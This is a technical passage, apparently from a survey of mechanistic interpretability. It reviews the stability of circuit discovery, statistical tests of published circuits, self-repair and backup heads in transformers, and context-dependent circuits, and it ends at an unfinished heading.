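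Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary. They tested edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and related methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, using the Mary-and-John, subject–verb agreement and year-completion tasks. Among other changes, they made 100 new sets of prompts by *bootstrap* resampling, which draws prompts at random from the original set and allows repeats.

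Circuits were compared by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. A circuit's error is the share of prompts on which its answer differs from the full model's.

| How the prompts changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 | 0.30 |
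| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. New prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did, which is surprising because resampling is meant to imitate drawing new prompts and should cause about as much variation if the sets are equally large. The paraphrasing experiments left out subject–verb agreement, so the last row is not directly comparable with the others.

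Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, to find out how much of the variation came from the gradient approximation. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean, whereas with plain edge attribution patching it was often larger than the mean. The approximation adds noise, but an edge's exact effect also depends on the prompt. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. That is small for a strong edge, but it can change the order of edges close to the threshold.

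Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges for completing a year. The circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), but their errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20. The versions differed in how they averaged scores and in which replacement activation they used. Changing the replacement activation changes the query, so the two circuits were partly answers to different questions, which makes them weaker evidence that one behaviour has two circuits. On the Mary-and-John task, all the versions found circuits that disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and similar error rates among poor circuits are weak evidence that several good ones exist.

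In some experiments on GPT-2 small, the Jaccard indices clustered around more than one value. This would happen if the method switched between a few distinct circuits, but a few borderline edges could have the same effect. Méloux and colleagues conclude that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. They recommend reporting the average index over at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

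Another response to instability is to combine the results of many runs. *The Parliament in the Model* describes CIRCUS, a method that repeats circuit discovery with different attribution methods, examples and thresholds. It scores each edge by the share of runs that contain it, and keeps the edges with high scores. This should remove edges that appear only by chance, but it can fail when the network has redundant components. If half the runs return {A} and the other half return {B}, each component has a score of 50%. Any cutoff above 50% removes both and leaves an empty circuit.

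### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six circuits from earlier research. Two belong to small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained models: the Mary-and-John and year-completion circuits in GPT-2 small, and two circuits in smaller transformers, one for continuing a repeated sequence (induction) and one for completing Python documentation.

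Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other. The test allows the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
- **Independence:** When the circuit is knocked out, the performance of the rest of the network should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that does nothing useful. To estimate the effect of useless edges, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and then removed one of the new edges, up to 10,000 times.

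| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary-and-John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass means different things in different columns. In the first two tests, a circuit passes if the data do not show a difference or a dependence, so a test with little statistical power would pass too many circuits. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

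The failures of minimality are most relevant to uniqueness, because they mean that smaller circuits can match the full model nearly as well as the published ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the Mary-and-John circuit, and about half from the year-completion circuit, with little effect on how closely each circuit matched the full model.

Two further tests compare a circuit with random circuits. The Mary-and-John and year-completion circuits matched the full model significantly better than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. The other two circuits did better than random circuits with 30% as many edges as the whole model. Knocking out any of the four circuits did more damage than knocking out random edges from outside it. When Shi and colleagues drew the random edges from the whole model instead, the circuit for Python documentation no longer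 passed this test.

Strangely, when Shi and colleagues used activations from corrupted prompts in the knockout test, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the Mary-and-John circuit or only the year-completion circuit. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead. They conclude that damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

A circuit can also fail the strict tests because the network has redundant components. The tests are based on three ideals: the circuit should reproduce the behaviour, the network should lose the behaviour without it, and it should contain nothing unnecessary. In the example with two copies, no circuit meets all three. The circuit {A} meets the first and third, but the network still works through B when A is removed. The circuit {A, B} meets the first two, but either component is unnecessary while the other remains.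 The Mary-and-John circuit includes backup heads, so redundancy may explain some of its failures.

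## Cancelling and compensating pathways in transformers

Ablating an important component can have little effect on the output. Other components may already have been counteracting it, later components may compensate once it is removed, or another component may have been performing the same function. Researchers often call all three "self-repair" or "backup behaviour", but they affect causal faithfulness differently, and different experiments reveal them.

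### Three ways to get a total effect of 0.3

Suppose attention head P adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer, but ablating P lowers the score by only 0.3. A second head, Q, could explain the difference in three ways:

- **Cancellation:** Q reads P's output and writes −0.7 times as much. The intact model's score is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. Without P, Q has nothing to oppose, and the score falls to 0.
- **Compensation:** Q writes nothing while P is active and 0.7 once P is gone. The score falls from 1.0 to 0.7.
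- **Redundancy:** Q writes 0.7 whatever P does, and a later component adds the two outputs but can't go above 1.0. The score again falls from 1.0 to 0.7.

| | Cancellation | Compensation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q's output in the intact model | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Q's output after ablating P | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Effect of ablating P | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Effect of ablating Q | +0.7 | 0 | 0 |
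| Effect of ablating both | −0.3 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Effect of ablating P with Q held at its intact value | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

Ablating head P alone gives the same result under cancellation, compensation and redundancy. Ablating both P and Q reveals compensation and redundancy, because the loss is much larger than the sum of the losses from ablating each head alone. To tell compensation from redundancy, a researcher has to check whether ablating P changed Q's output. A researcher can detect cancellation by ablating Q alone, or by ablating P while holding Q fixed, as in path patching.

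In a linear model, Q computes −0.7·P under cancellation and 0.7 − 0.7·P under compensation. The formulas differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect correlations, so independence tests can't distinguish them. The constant matters to circuit researchers because it determines what Q contributes in the intact model.

If every component had some noise of its own, cancellation would violate causal faithfulness only if Q offset P exactly, and compensation would violate it only if Q restored the whole loss. At 0.7, faithfulness holds, but the remaining dependence is weak and a test could miss it. Redundancy alone doesn't violate faithfulness. If P and Q varied independently, the output would depend on each of them, because the other would sometimes be off. Faithfulness does fail if P and Q both copy the same word from the prompt without noise, as with the copied coin flip, but that failure is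 due to determinism.

The cancelling case follows an example of what Rushing and Nanda call erasure in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They exclude the case where an earlier component drives both P and Q, and Q doesn't take P's output as input. In that case, ablating P removes the full 1.0, and only ablating the earlier component shows that the two paths oppose each other.

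### Negative and backup heads in GPT-2 small

The Mary-and-John circuit contains opposing heads and backup heads. The opposing heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer and position), attend to "Mary" like the heads that copy the right name, but they write in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model avoid confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily.

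They discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any copying heads. When they knocked out all three known ones together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the ablated model and found that heads that had done little before were now writing the name to the output. They then examined how the eight with the largest direct influence behaved in the intact model. Four resembled the copying heads, two attended to both names equally and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. "Backup head" therefore describes how a head responds to an ablation, and such heads may do different things when nothing is ablated.

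Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* instead ablates the three copying heads and ranks the other 141 by how much more each one matters than it did in the intact model. This ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when the ranking uses ablations in the intact model.

A second reason the loss after the knockout is small is that the opposing heads stop opposing. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains how these heads oppose a prediction. In the sentence "All's fair in love and war", earlier components predict a second "love" after "and", because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

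McDougall and colleagues checked this account against the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose scores the head lowers most. For 95.7%, the head attends to the token more than to any other when the model is predicting it. They then removed everything the head does except these two behaviours. On ordinary web text, the reduced head kept 76.9% of the original's effect on the output.

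On the Mary-and-John task, the copying heads supply the prediction that head 10.7 suppresses. McDougall and colleagues ablated all three copying heads and compared every later head's direct contribution before and after. The two opposing heads accounted for 39% of the total rise in these contributions. Backup heads also contributed to the rise, but through a different mechanism. They normally attend less to a name that the copying heads have already copied, so they attend to it more after the ablation. In the terms used above, the opposing heads are a case of cancellation and the backup heads are a case of compensation.

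This kind of opposition can benefit the model. Removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, which may be why training preserved a head that often works against the others. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether such heads form for this reason. They also suggest that the heads may correct earlier components that copy words too readily.

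### The Hydra effect and self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same responses in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They ablated whole layers instead of single heads, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. For each ablation, they compared the layer's direct effect on the top token's score with the change in the direct effects of all later layers.

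*The Hydra Effect* reports that when attention layer 18 was ablated on one prompt, attention layer 20 raised the top token's score by more than before. The paper calls this response the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, the same proportion as in the worked example.

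The share due to each response changed with depth. For earlier layers, more of the response came from later attention layers. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response, and nearly all of the response came from MLP blocks whose opposing effect shrank. The most predictable self-repair in this model was therefore mainly a reduction in cancellation.

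Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But backup behavior also appears in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training sometimes damages components by accident, which would have a similar effect to dropout, but they didn't test this.

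Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers and narrow tasks to single heads on ordinary text, using models from several families. They define self-repair as

change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

For head P this is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. They measured self-repair for every head in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on a million tokens. Many heads showed it, including some in the last layer, but it was seldom complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the response was larger than the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

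Self-repair in the last layer needs an explanation, because in Pythia models no attention head or MLP block comes after it. The cause is LayerNorm, the step that divides the residual stream by a factor S, proportional to its length, before the final output. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains is scaled up. The change in the score is

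(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss. On average across many heads and layers, this rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough because they had to cap extreme values at 0% and 100%.

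The type of ablation also matters. Ablating one head in Pythia-160M reduced S on 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on another text, 99% with a mean, and 100% with zero. Some self-repair is therefore a side effect of the experiment, and holding LayerNorm's scale at its original value during the ablation removes that part.

Much of the rest came from a few MLP neurons that had been opposing the head. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was greatest. A circuit that included only the neurons most active on average would miss many of those that compensate for the head.

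Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components work by improving on the current prediction in the residual stream. On this view, a head carries out a task whenever earlier components have left it undone, whether or not an experimenter has removed an earlier head. Their evidence is that the backup heads in GPT-2 small began to copy names when given the residual stream that the copying heads normally read. But they note that other components don't seem to compensate at all for the removal of some heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences.

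### Separating the responses in newer work

Two papers from late 2026 examine whether self-repair is a reaction to damage or part of normal operation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) takes Pythia-410M and removes, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from the context. As more heads are removed, the backup response grows and copy suppression weakens, with almost no copy suppression left after the tenth.

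The paper also tests what triggers each response. It removes the retrieval heads' contribution only from the input to selected later heads, rather than ablating the retrieval heads completely. The backup heads' contribution, which had increased after full ablation, now hardly changed or fell slightly, while the copy-suppression heads wrote more strongly than before. Losing the direct input from the retrieval heads is therefore not enough to activate the backup heads, and the effect of ablation must also reach them by other routes. A researcher who patched only the edges between retrieval heads and backup heads would wrongly conclude that the backup heads don't respond to the retrieval heads.

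*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent repair is opposition that was already present in the intact model. It varies the size of an ablation and measures how another direction's total effect changes. On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the heads it could test followed the predicted relationship, and all seven were counterweights, meaning heads that oppose the answer. It also cites a study by Oskin of 18 models, in which the contributions opposing the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those supporting it. If that is right, cancellation between components is normal in language models. But the study adds up contributions to the score of a single token, and a model can predict a token with a low score if the others score even lower.

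*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies vision-language models on images that conflict with what the model has learned. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL model, ablating 21 heads together changed many answers. For 85.5% of those, ablating any one head alone did not change the answer. In the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma, the figure was 35.3%, and one head produced 60.3% of the group's effect.

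Single ablations did move the scores, by between 0.2 and 1.7, but not enough to change which answer came first, so this is not redundancy. If 21 heads each contribute 0.5 to a lead of 8, removing any one leaves a lead of 7.5, and removing all of them reverses it. A measure that records only whether the top answer changes can therefore make heads that contribute independently look interchangeable.

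### Redundant causes and broken chains

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces these problems to the idea of causation behind most ablation experiments. In the philosopher David Lewis's account, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. By Lewis's account, the breakage depends on neither rock. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it corresponds to redundancy in a network.

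In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's hits nothing. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Researchers can find such backups by ablating the known components and testing again. Simultaneous redundancy is harder to find because researchers don't know which components to ablate together.

Testing every combination is impossible, so researchers search greedily. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information* (2026) repeatedly adds to the ablated set the head whose ablation does the most extra damage. The search stops after ten heads, or when the extra damage falls below 5% of the damage from the first head. This can reveal a head that looked unimportant while its partner was working. But the search considers only the 30 heads with the largest effects when ablated alone, so it may miss a head with a perfect substitute.

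Mueller also argues that dependence isn't always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. The hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. This is another case of cancellation, because the boulder threatens the hiker directly but also protects the hiker by making the hiker duck.

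Mueller cites conditions under which C must depend on A if B depends on A and C depends on B. It is enough that every path from A to C passes through B and that A can bring about every value B can take. Few components in a transformer meet the first condition, because the residual stream lets information bypass them. A circuit can therefore contain a strong edge from A to B and another from B to C even though changing A barely changes C.

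A method can therefore leave out a component's causes. Mueller re-examined Marks and colleagues' circuit for continuing a numbered list in Pythia-70M. Its nodes are features, learned directions in activation space that respond to recognisable patterns. One feature in layer 3 raised the score of the next number in a sequence, but the circuit showed no edges leading into that feature.

Mueller ran the same discovery method with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit contained the missing steps. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, features in the next detected sequences of numbers, and features in the one after that detected increasing sequences. In a parallel chain, features that detected commas led to features that detected commas within lists of numbers. All of these features affected the layer 3 feature, but they affected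 the model's output too little to be included in the original circuit.

Including every such local cause would make circuits unreadable. The new circuit also contained features for numbered citations, which probably reflected the sampled texts more than the general ability to count. Mueller recommends using more varied prompts to filter out such features. For redundant causes, he recommends activating normally inactive components as well as ablating active ones.

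### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Denoising, which restores clean values in a corrupted run, is a cheaper way to look for redundancy than ablating many combinations. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* works out what it adds by treating the inputs to a component as one of three gates:

- In an AND gate, the component is active only if all its inputs are.
- In an OR gate, one active input is enough.
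- In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately.

Noising misses the inputs to an OR gate, such as two heads that can each supply "Mary", but denoising finds them. Noising finds the inputs to an AND gate because corrupting any one of them switches the gate off. Denoising misses them because restoring one input does nothing while another is still corrupted. Both procedures find the inputs to an ADDER gate.

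| Edge belongs to | Noising finds it | Denoising finds it |
|---|---|---|
| AND gate | Yes | No |
| OR gate | No | Yes |
| ADDER gate | Yes | Yes |

A greedy search such as ACDC does slightly better than expected from the table, because with noising it still keeps one edge of each OR gate. The order of the tests determines which edge it keeps.

The paper ran both procedures, compared the edges they found, and used the table to assign each edge to a gate. It then removed one or two edges from each gate of the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small and measured the change in KL divergence. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. The single-edge results largely follow from how the paper selected the edges, so the comparison between removing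 one edge and removing two is stronger evidence.

Combining noising and denoising gave more complete circuits. The paper compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on three tasks: the names task, completing a year, and choosing between pronouns such as "herself" and "themselves". Knocking out a combined circuit damaged the behaviour more than knocking out one found by noising alone. Combined and noising-only circuits were about equally faithful, while circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful.

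When each search was repeated with 30 random seeds, pairs of combined circuits also differed on fewer edges. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the names task, combining the procedures reduced the average difference by about 22 edges for ACDC, 5 for edge attribution patching and 90 for learned masks. Some of the instability in circuit discovery therefore comes from arbitrary choices between redundant edges.

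Almost all the inputs to an OR gate came from heads with the same function, while those to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. This suggests that the OR gates reflect real redundancy. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The OR edges are close to an example of it, though only in a small model. Denoising can find an edge only if it carries useful information in the clean run, so these inputs were already active before any ablation.

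For the same reason, the combined method can miss backup heads. A backup head writes little in the clean run, so corrupting its output or copying that output into a corrupted run has little effect. The head becomes visible only after the heads it replaces have been ablated.

Cancellation doesn't fit the three gates either. Suppose two edges contribute +1.0 and −0.7. Each changes the output in both procedures, so the method would classify them as an ADDER gate. KL divergence doesn't show that their signs are opposite. The paper acknowledges that other gates may exist, such as XOR. The number of gates of each type also depends on the search method. ACDC finds similar numbers of all three, whereas learned masks find mostly ADDER edges.

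### Following one path at a time

Scoring whole paths shows opposed effects directly. In the cancelling example, P affects the output by 1.0 along its direct path and by −0.7 along the path through Q. Ablating P shows only the sum of these effects, 0.3.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, isolate a path by passing a change along it and nowhere else. To remove the path from a through b to the output, they compute

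- change sent by a = −(a's output)
- change sent by b = b(input + change sent by a) − b(input)

and add only the second change to the final residual stream. Ordinary edge patching lets b's new output reach every later component, so the result includes all the paths that continue from b.

A transformer has far too many paths to test each one, so Brunello and colleagues start at the output and extend a path backwards only while its score stays above a threshold. They assume that a longer path contributes no more than the shorter one it extends, but cancellation can break this assumption. If two inputs to a component contribute +1.0 and −1.0 through it, the component's own path scores about zero, and the search stops before reaching either input. The threshold must also apply to the absolute value of the score, or the search will discard paths that oppose the answer.

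On the Mary-and-John task, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in the hand-built circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. On the MIB benchmark, the version that replaces activations with those from another prompt had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small, among the best results. For Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.57 on the names task and 0.54 on multiple choice, not far from the 0.72 and 0.73 that random scores produced. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few paths in the larger model. To enter the benchmark, they also had to score each edge by summing the scores of its paths, which can make opposing paths cancel again.

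Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, argue that path patching still has the problems Mueller describes, because it ablates a single component or edge and observes what follows. They instead rewrite each layer of GPT-2 small as a sum of 29 terms. An MLP block isn't linear, so they separate its inputs by adding a correction:

MLP(a + x) = MLP(a) + MLP(x) + correction

The correction is the term that makes the equation exact. Paths through a and paths through x then have separate terms, and removing one term leaves the other unchanged.

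They looked for the paths behind three skills, including continuing a repeated sequence. Removing a skill's paths (between 325 and 622) almost always stopped the model from producing its original token. Removing 500 random paths had much less effect. This shows that the selected paths matter, but not how they interact. If a and x are redundant, their interaction is in the correction term, which belongs to neither path.

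### How close cancellation comes to being exact

None of these studies demonstrates a stable, exact cancellation in a trained language model. In the Chinchilla model, the response to an ablation was proportionally smaller than the direct effect at every layer past the thirteenth. Rushing and Nanda found the closest case, a head in Pythia-410M with a sizeable direct effect. The change in the score after ablating this head showed no clear relation to its direct effect, and they suggest that self-repair may be nearly complete for some heads.

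On single tokens, the compensating response is sometimes smaller and sometimes larger than the direct effect, so the two must occasionally be almost equal. These matches are coincidences that would disappear with a different prompt. This agrees with the theorems showing that violations of causal faithfulness have measure zero.

Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair does limited harm to circuit discovery. Researchers need to know whether a component matters, not exactly how much, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A head whose measured effect shrinks from 1.0 to 0.3 may still stand out. Researchers are more likely to miss groups of components and components whose effects are close to the threshold for inclusion. Ablating all three copying heads in GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so a researcher who required a 10% reduction would have left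 out the heads that write the answer.

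## Circuits that change with the input

A component that matters on one prompt can contribute nothing on another. In Pythia-160M, for example, the neurons that compensated for an ablated head varied from token to token. Circuit researchers disagree about how often such changes occur in language models. Statisticians have extended causal graphs to include arrows that are active only under certain conditions. When a discovery algorithm returns different circuits for different prompts, the network may be using different mechanisms, or the algorithm may be returning different members of the same circuit equivalence class.

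### A switch between two inputs

Suppose Y copies A when a switch S is 1, and copies B when S is 0. The causal graph needs arrows from A, B and S to Y, because changing any of the three changes Y in some situation. But while S is 1, changing B has no effect. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, called this a context-specific independence: it holds only when certain variables take certain values. In the context S = 1,

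P(Y | A, B, S = 1) = P(Y | A, S = 1)

An ordinary causal graph can't show that Y depends on B when S is 0 but not when S is 1. *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2013) explains that such a graph can express only independences that hold for every value of the conditioning variables. The arrow from B to Y has to stay because Y depends on B when S is 0. The arrow is inactive when S is 1, but this does not violate causal faithfulness.

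The switch itself is easier to miss. If A and B are each 1 half the time, then Y is 1 half the time whatever S is, so Y is independent of S, just as the bell was independent of each coin. This does violate causal faithfulness.

A labelled graph adds the missing information. In *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (2020), each arrow has a label listing the values of the other parents for which the arrow is inactive. Here the label on A → Y is S = 0, and the label on B → Y is S = 1. To find the graph for a context, we delete every arrow that is inactive in it. If the variables that define the context and any others we condition on d-separate two variables in the reduced graph, the two are independent in that context, given those others.

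### A causal graph for each context

Duarte and Solus (2021), in *Representation of Context-Specific Causal Models with Observational and Interventional Data*, describe a family of models called CStrees. A CStree starts as a tree diagram that branches once for each variable, in causal order. Branching points form a group if the next variable has the same probabilities at all of them, and each group must contain every point that agrees on certain earlier values. With a little noise in Y, the switch has eight branching points before Y, one for each combination of S, A and B. They form four groups:

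- S = 1 and A = 1
- S = 1 and A = 0
- S = 0 and B = 1
- S = 0 and B = 0

Duarte and Solus prove that every CStree is equivalent to a collection of causal graphs, one for each context in which some independence holds. Two CStrees imply the same independences exactly when they have the same contexts and, in each context, their graphs have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. This is the Verma–Pearl theorem applied one context at a time. As variables are added, the number of possible CStrees grows much faster than the number of causal graphs. Four yes-or-no variables allow 59,136 CStrees, compared with 543 causal graphs, and five variables allow about 26 billion CStrees.

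All the graphs in a CStree share one causal order, so evidence about the direction of arrows in one context can determine directions in another. Duarte and Solus fitted a CStree to data on heart disease risk factors in 1,814 men. Among men with mentally strenuous jobs, physical work and blood pressure were independent, and both were adjacent to smoking. This makes smoking a collider, which fixes the direction of both arrows for the other men too. It also makes blood pressure a cause of smoking, which is hard to believe. An unmeasured common cause, such as age, is a more likely explanation.

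Interventions can have the same effect. In another of their examples, with four variables, the experimenter intervenes only when the first variable takes one of its two values. The results show that the fourth variable comes last in the order, which determines the direction of an arrow in the graph for the other value, where nobody intervened.

The presence of an arrow does not carry over in this way. Setting A and B while S is 1 shows that Y responds to A and not to B in that context. It does not show what Y responds to when S is 0. In a transformer, the layers determine the direction of every arrow, so circuit researchers already know the part that carries over between contexts. They still have to test which arrows matter in each context, and a network with ten independent switches has 1,024 contexts. The theorems also require every combination of values to be possible, so again they do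 not apply to recorded activations.

### Attention and ReLU as switches

Many networks use neurons with a ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If A and B always lie between 0 and 10, two such neurons can build the switch exactly:

Y = ReLU(A + 10·S − 10) + ReLU(B − 10·S)

When S is 1, the first term equals A and the second is zero. When S is 0, the first is zero and the second equals B. The weights are the same in both cases, so the computation graph doesn't change, but a different edge carries the information.

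Attention works similarly. A head gives each earlier position a score and uses an exponential function to turn the scores into weights that sum to 1. If there are only two positions, and the one holding A scores 8 points more than the one holding B, A gets 99.97% of the weight. On another prompt, the scores may be reversed.

These weights never reach zero, and GPT-2 uses a smoothed version of ReLU, so an edge that is switched off usually still carries a little information. Context-specific independence therefore holds only approximately in a transformer.

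### Averaging over both positions of a switch

Circuit discovery methods usually average each edge's score over all the prompts. Suppose A and B are 1 on every clean prompt and 0 on every corrupted one, while S is 1 for half of the prompt pairs and 0 for the rest. Exact patching then gives these scores:

| Edge | Score when S = 1 | Score when S = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
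| B → Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| S → Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network that computed Y = (A + B)/2 on every prompt would have the same averages, even though it has no switch. In the network with the switch, the edge from S scores zero because S is the same in both prompts of a pair. Someone looking only at the averages could therefore conclude that Y always uses both inputs, and miss that S chooses between them.

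The circuit depends on the mixture of prompts. If S is 1 on 90% of prompts, the averages for A and B are 0.9 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.2 removes B. The remaining circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 but fails completely on every prompt with S = 0. Averaging can also miss an edge that matters on every prompt. If Y were A when S is 1 and −A when S is 0, the edge from A would average zero in an even mixture.

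### One circuit for two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao, in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately created such mixtures using four tasks: the Mary-and-John task, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, where the model must recall which object is in which box. For each task, they kept the top 5% of a model's edges. They then ran the same method on an even mixture of prompts from two tasks.

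In Llama-3.1-8B, the results for addition and entity binding were:

| Prompts used for discovery | Circuit faithfulness on addition | Circuit faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as the specialised ones. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

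The percentages also suggest that the addition circuit was larger than necessary. The circuits are equal in size, so the mixed circuit contains only about 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it scores the same on addition. The other 57% of the addition circuit's edges must be unnecessary or replaceable.

Rai and colleagues then asked whether a single task can also involve several mechanisms. They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the number of items or the subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant. They counted a circuit as transferring to another variant if it scored about as well there as that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise in the test prompts.

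| Task | Both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The table counts pairs of variants across three models. Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways, but 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, so the total mostly reflects that task. Some of the entity-binding failures are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

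One-way transfer may occur because one variant's mechanism includes the other's, as a mechanism for three names might include what is needed for two, or because the mechanisms are distinct but overlap. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are stronger evidence of different mechanisms.

To avoid mixing mechanisms, Rai and colleagues group the prompts before averaging. They score every edge on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. In the switch example, the prompts would form two clusters, one with scores of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the other with 0 for A and 1 for B.

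When they mixed Mary-and-John prompts with repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, the method returned seven clusters, none of which contained both tasks. It also separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed both ways. In four of those pairs, circuits from different clusters clearly worked on different variants. For the other pairs, the structure of the clusters' circuits was no more consistent than that of circuits from random groups, so the method detects large differences better than small ones.

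### Different templates, different edges

Wu and colleagues argue that circuits can vary even between prompts for the same task. They took 1,000 prompts for one task, written from several sentence templates, and searched for a circuit separately on each prompt. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group shared many edges, while circuits from different groups shared almost none. Circuits also depended on the template in other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

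A task can be phrased in endless ways, so Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for it may be unattainable. They also doubt that changing a known circuit will reliably control behaviour on unfamiliar wording. In one case, patching a circuit they had found on a different prompt should have made plural verbs more likely, but it made singular verbs more likely.

They also tested models that OpenAI researchers had trained to have few nonzero weights, to see whether sparsity would force different templates to share a circuit. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap may therefore come from components that serve several purposes rather than from a more general mechanism.

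Apart from the plural-verb case, this argument relies on overlap. Sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain the differences between groups of templates, because circuits within each group were similar. But in a network with two copies of an input, small differences between templates could consistently lead the algorithm to select {A} for one template and {B} for the other. Those circuits would have no overlap but would be interchangeable.

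### Different circuits for rare and common words

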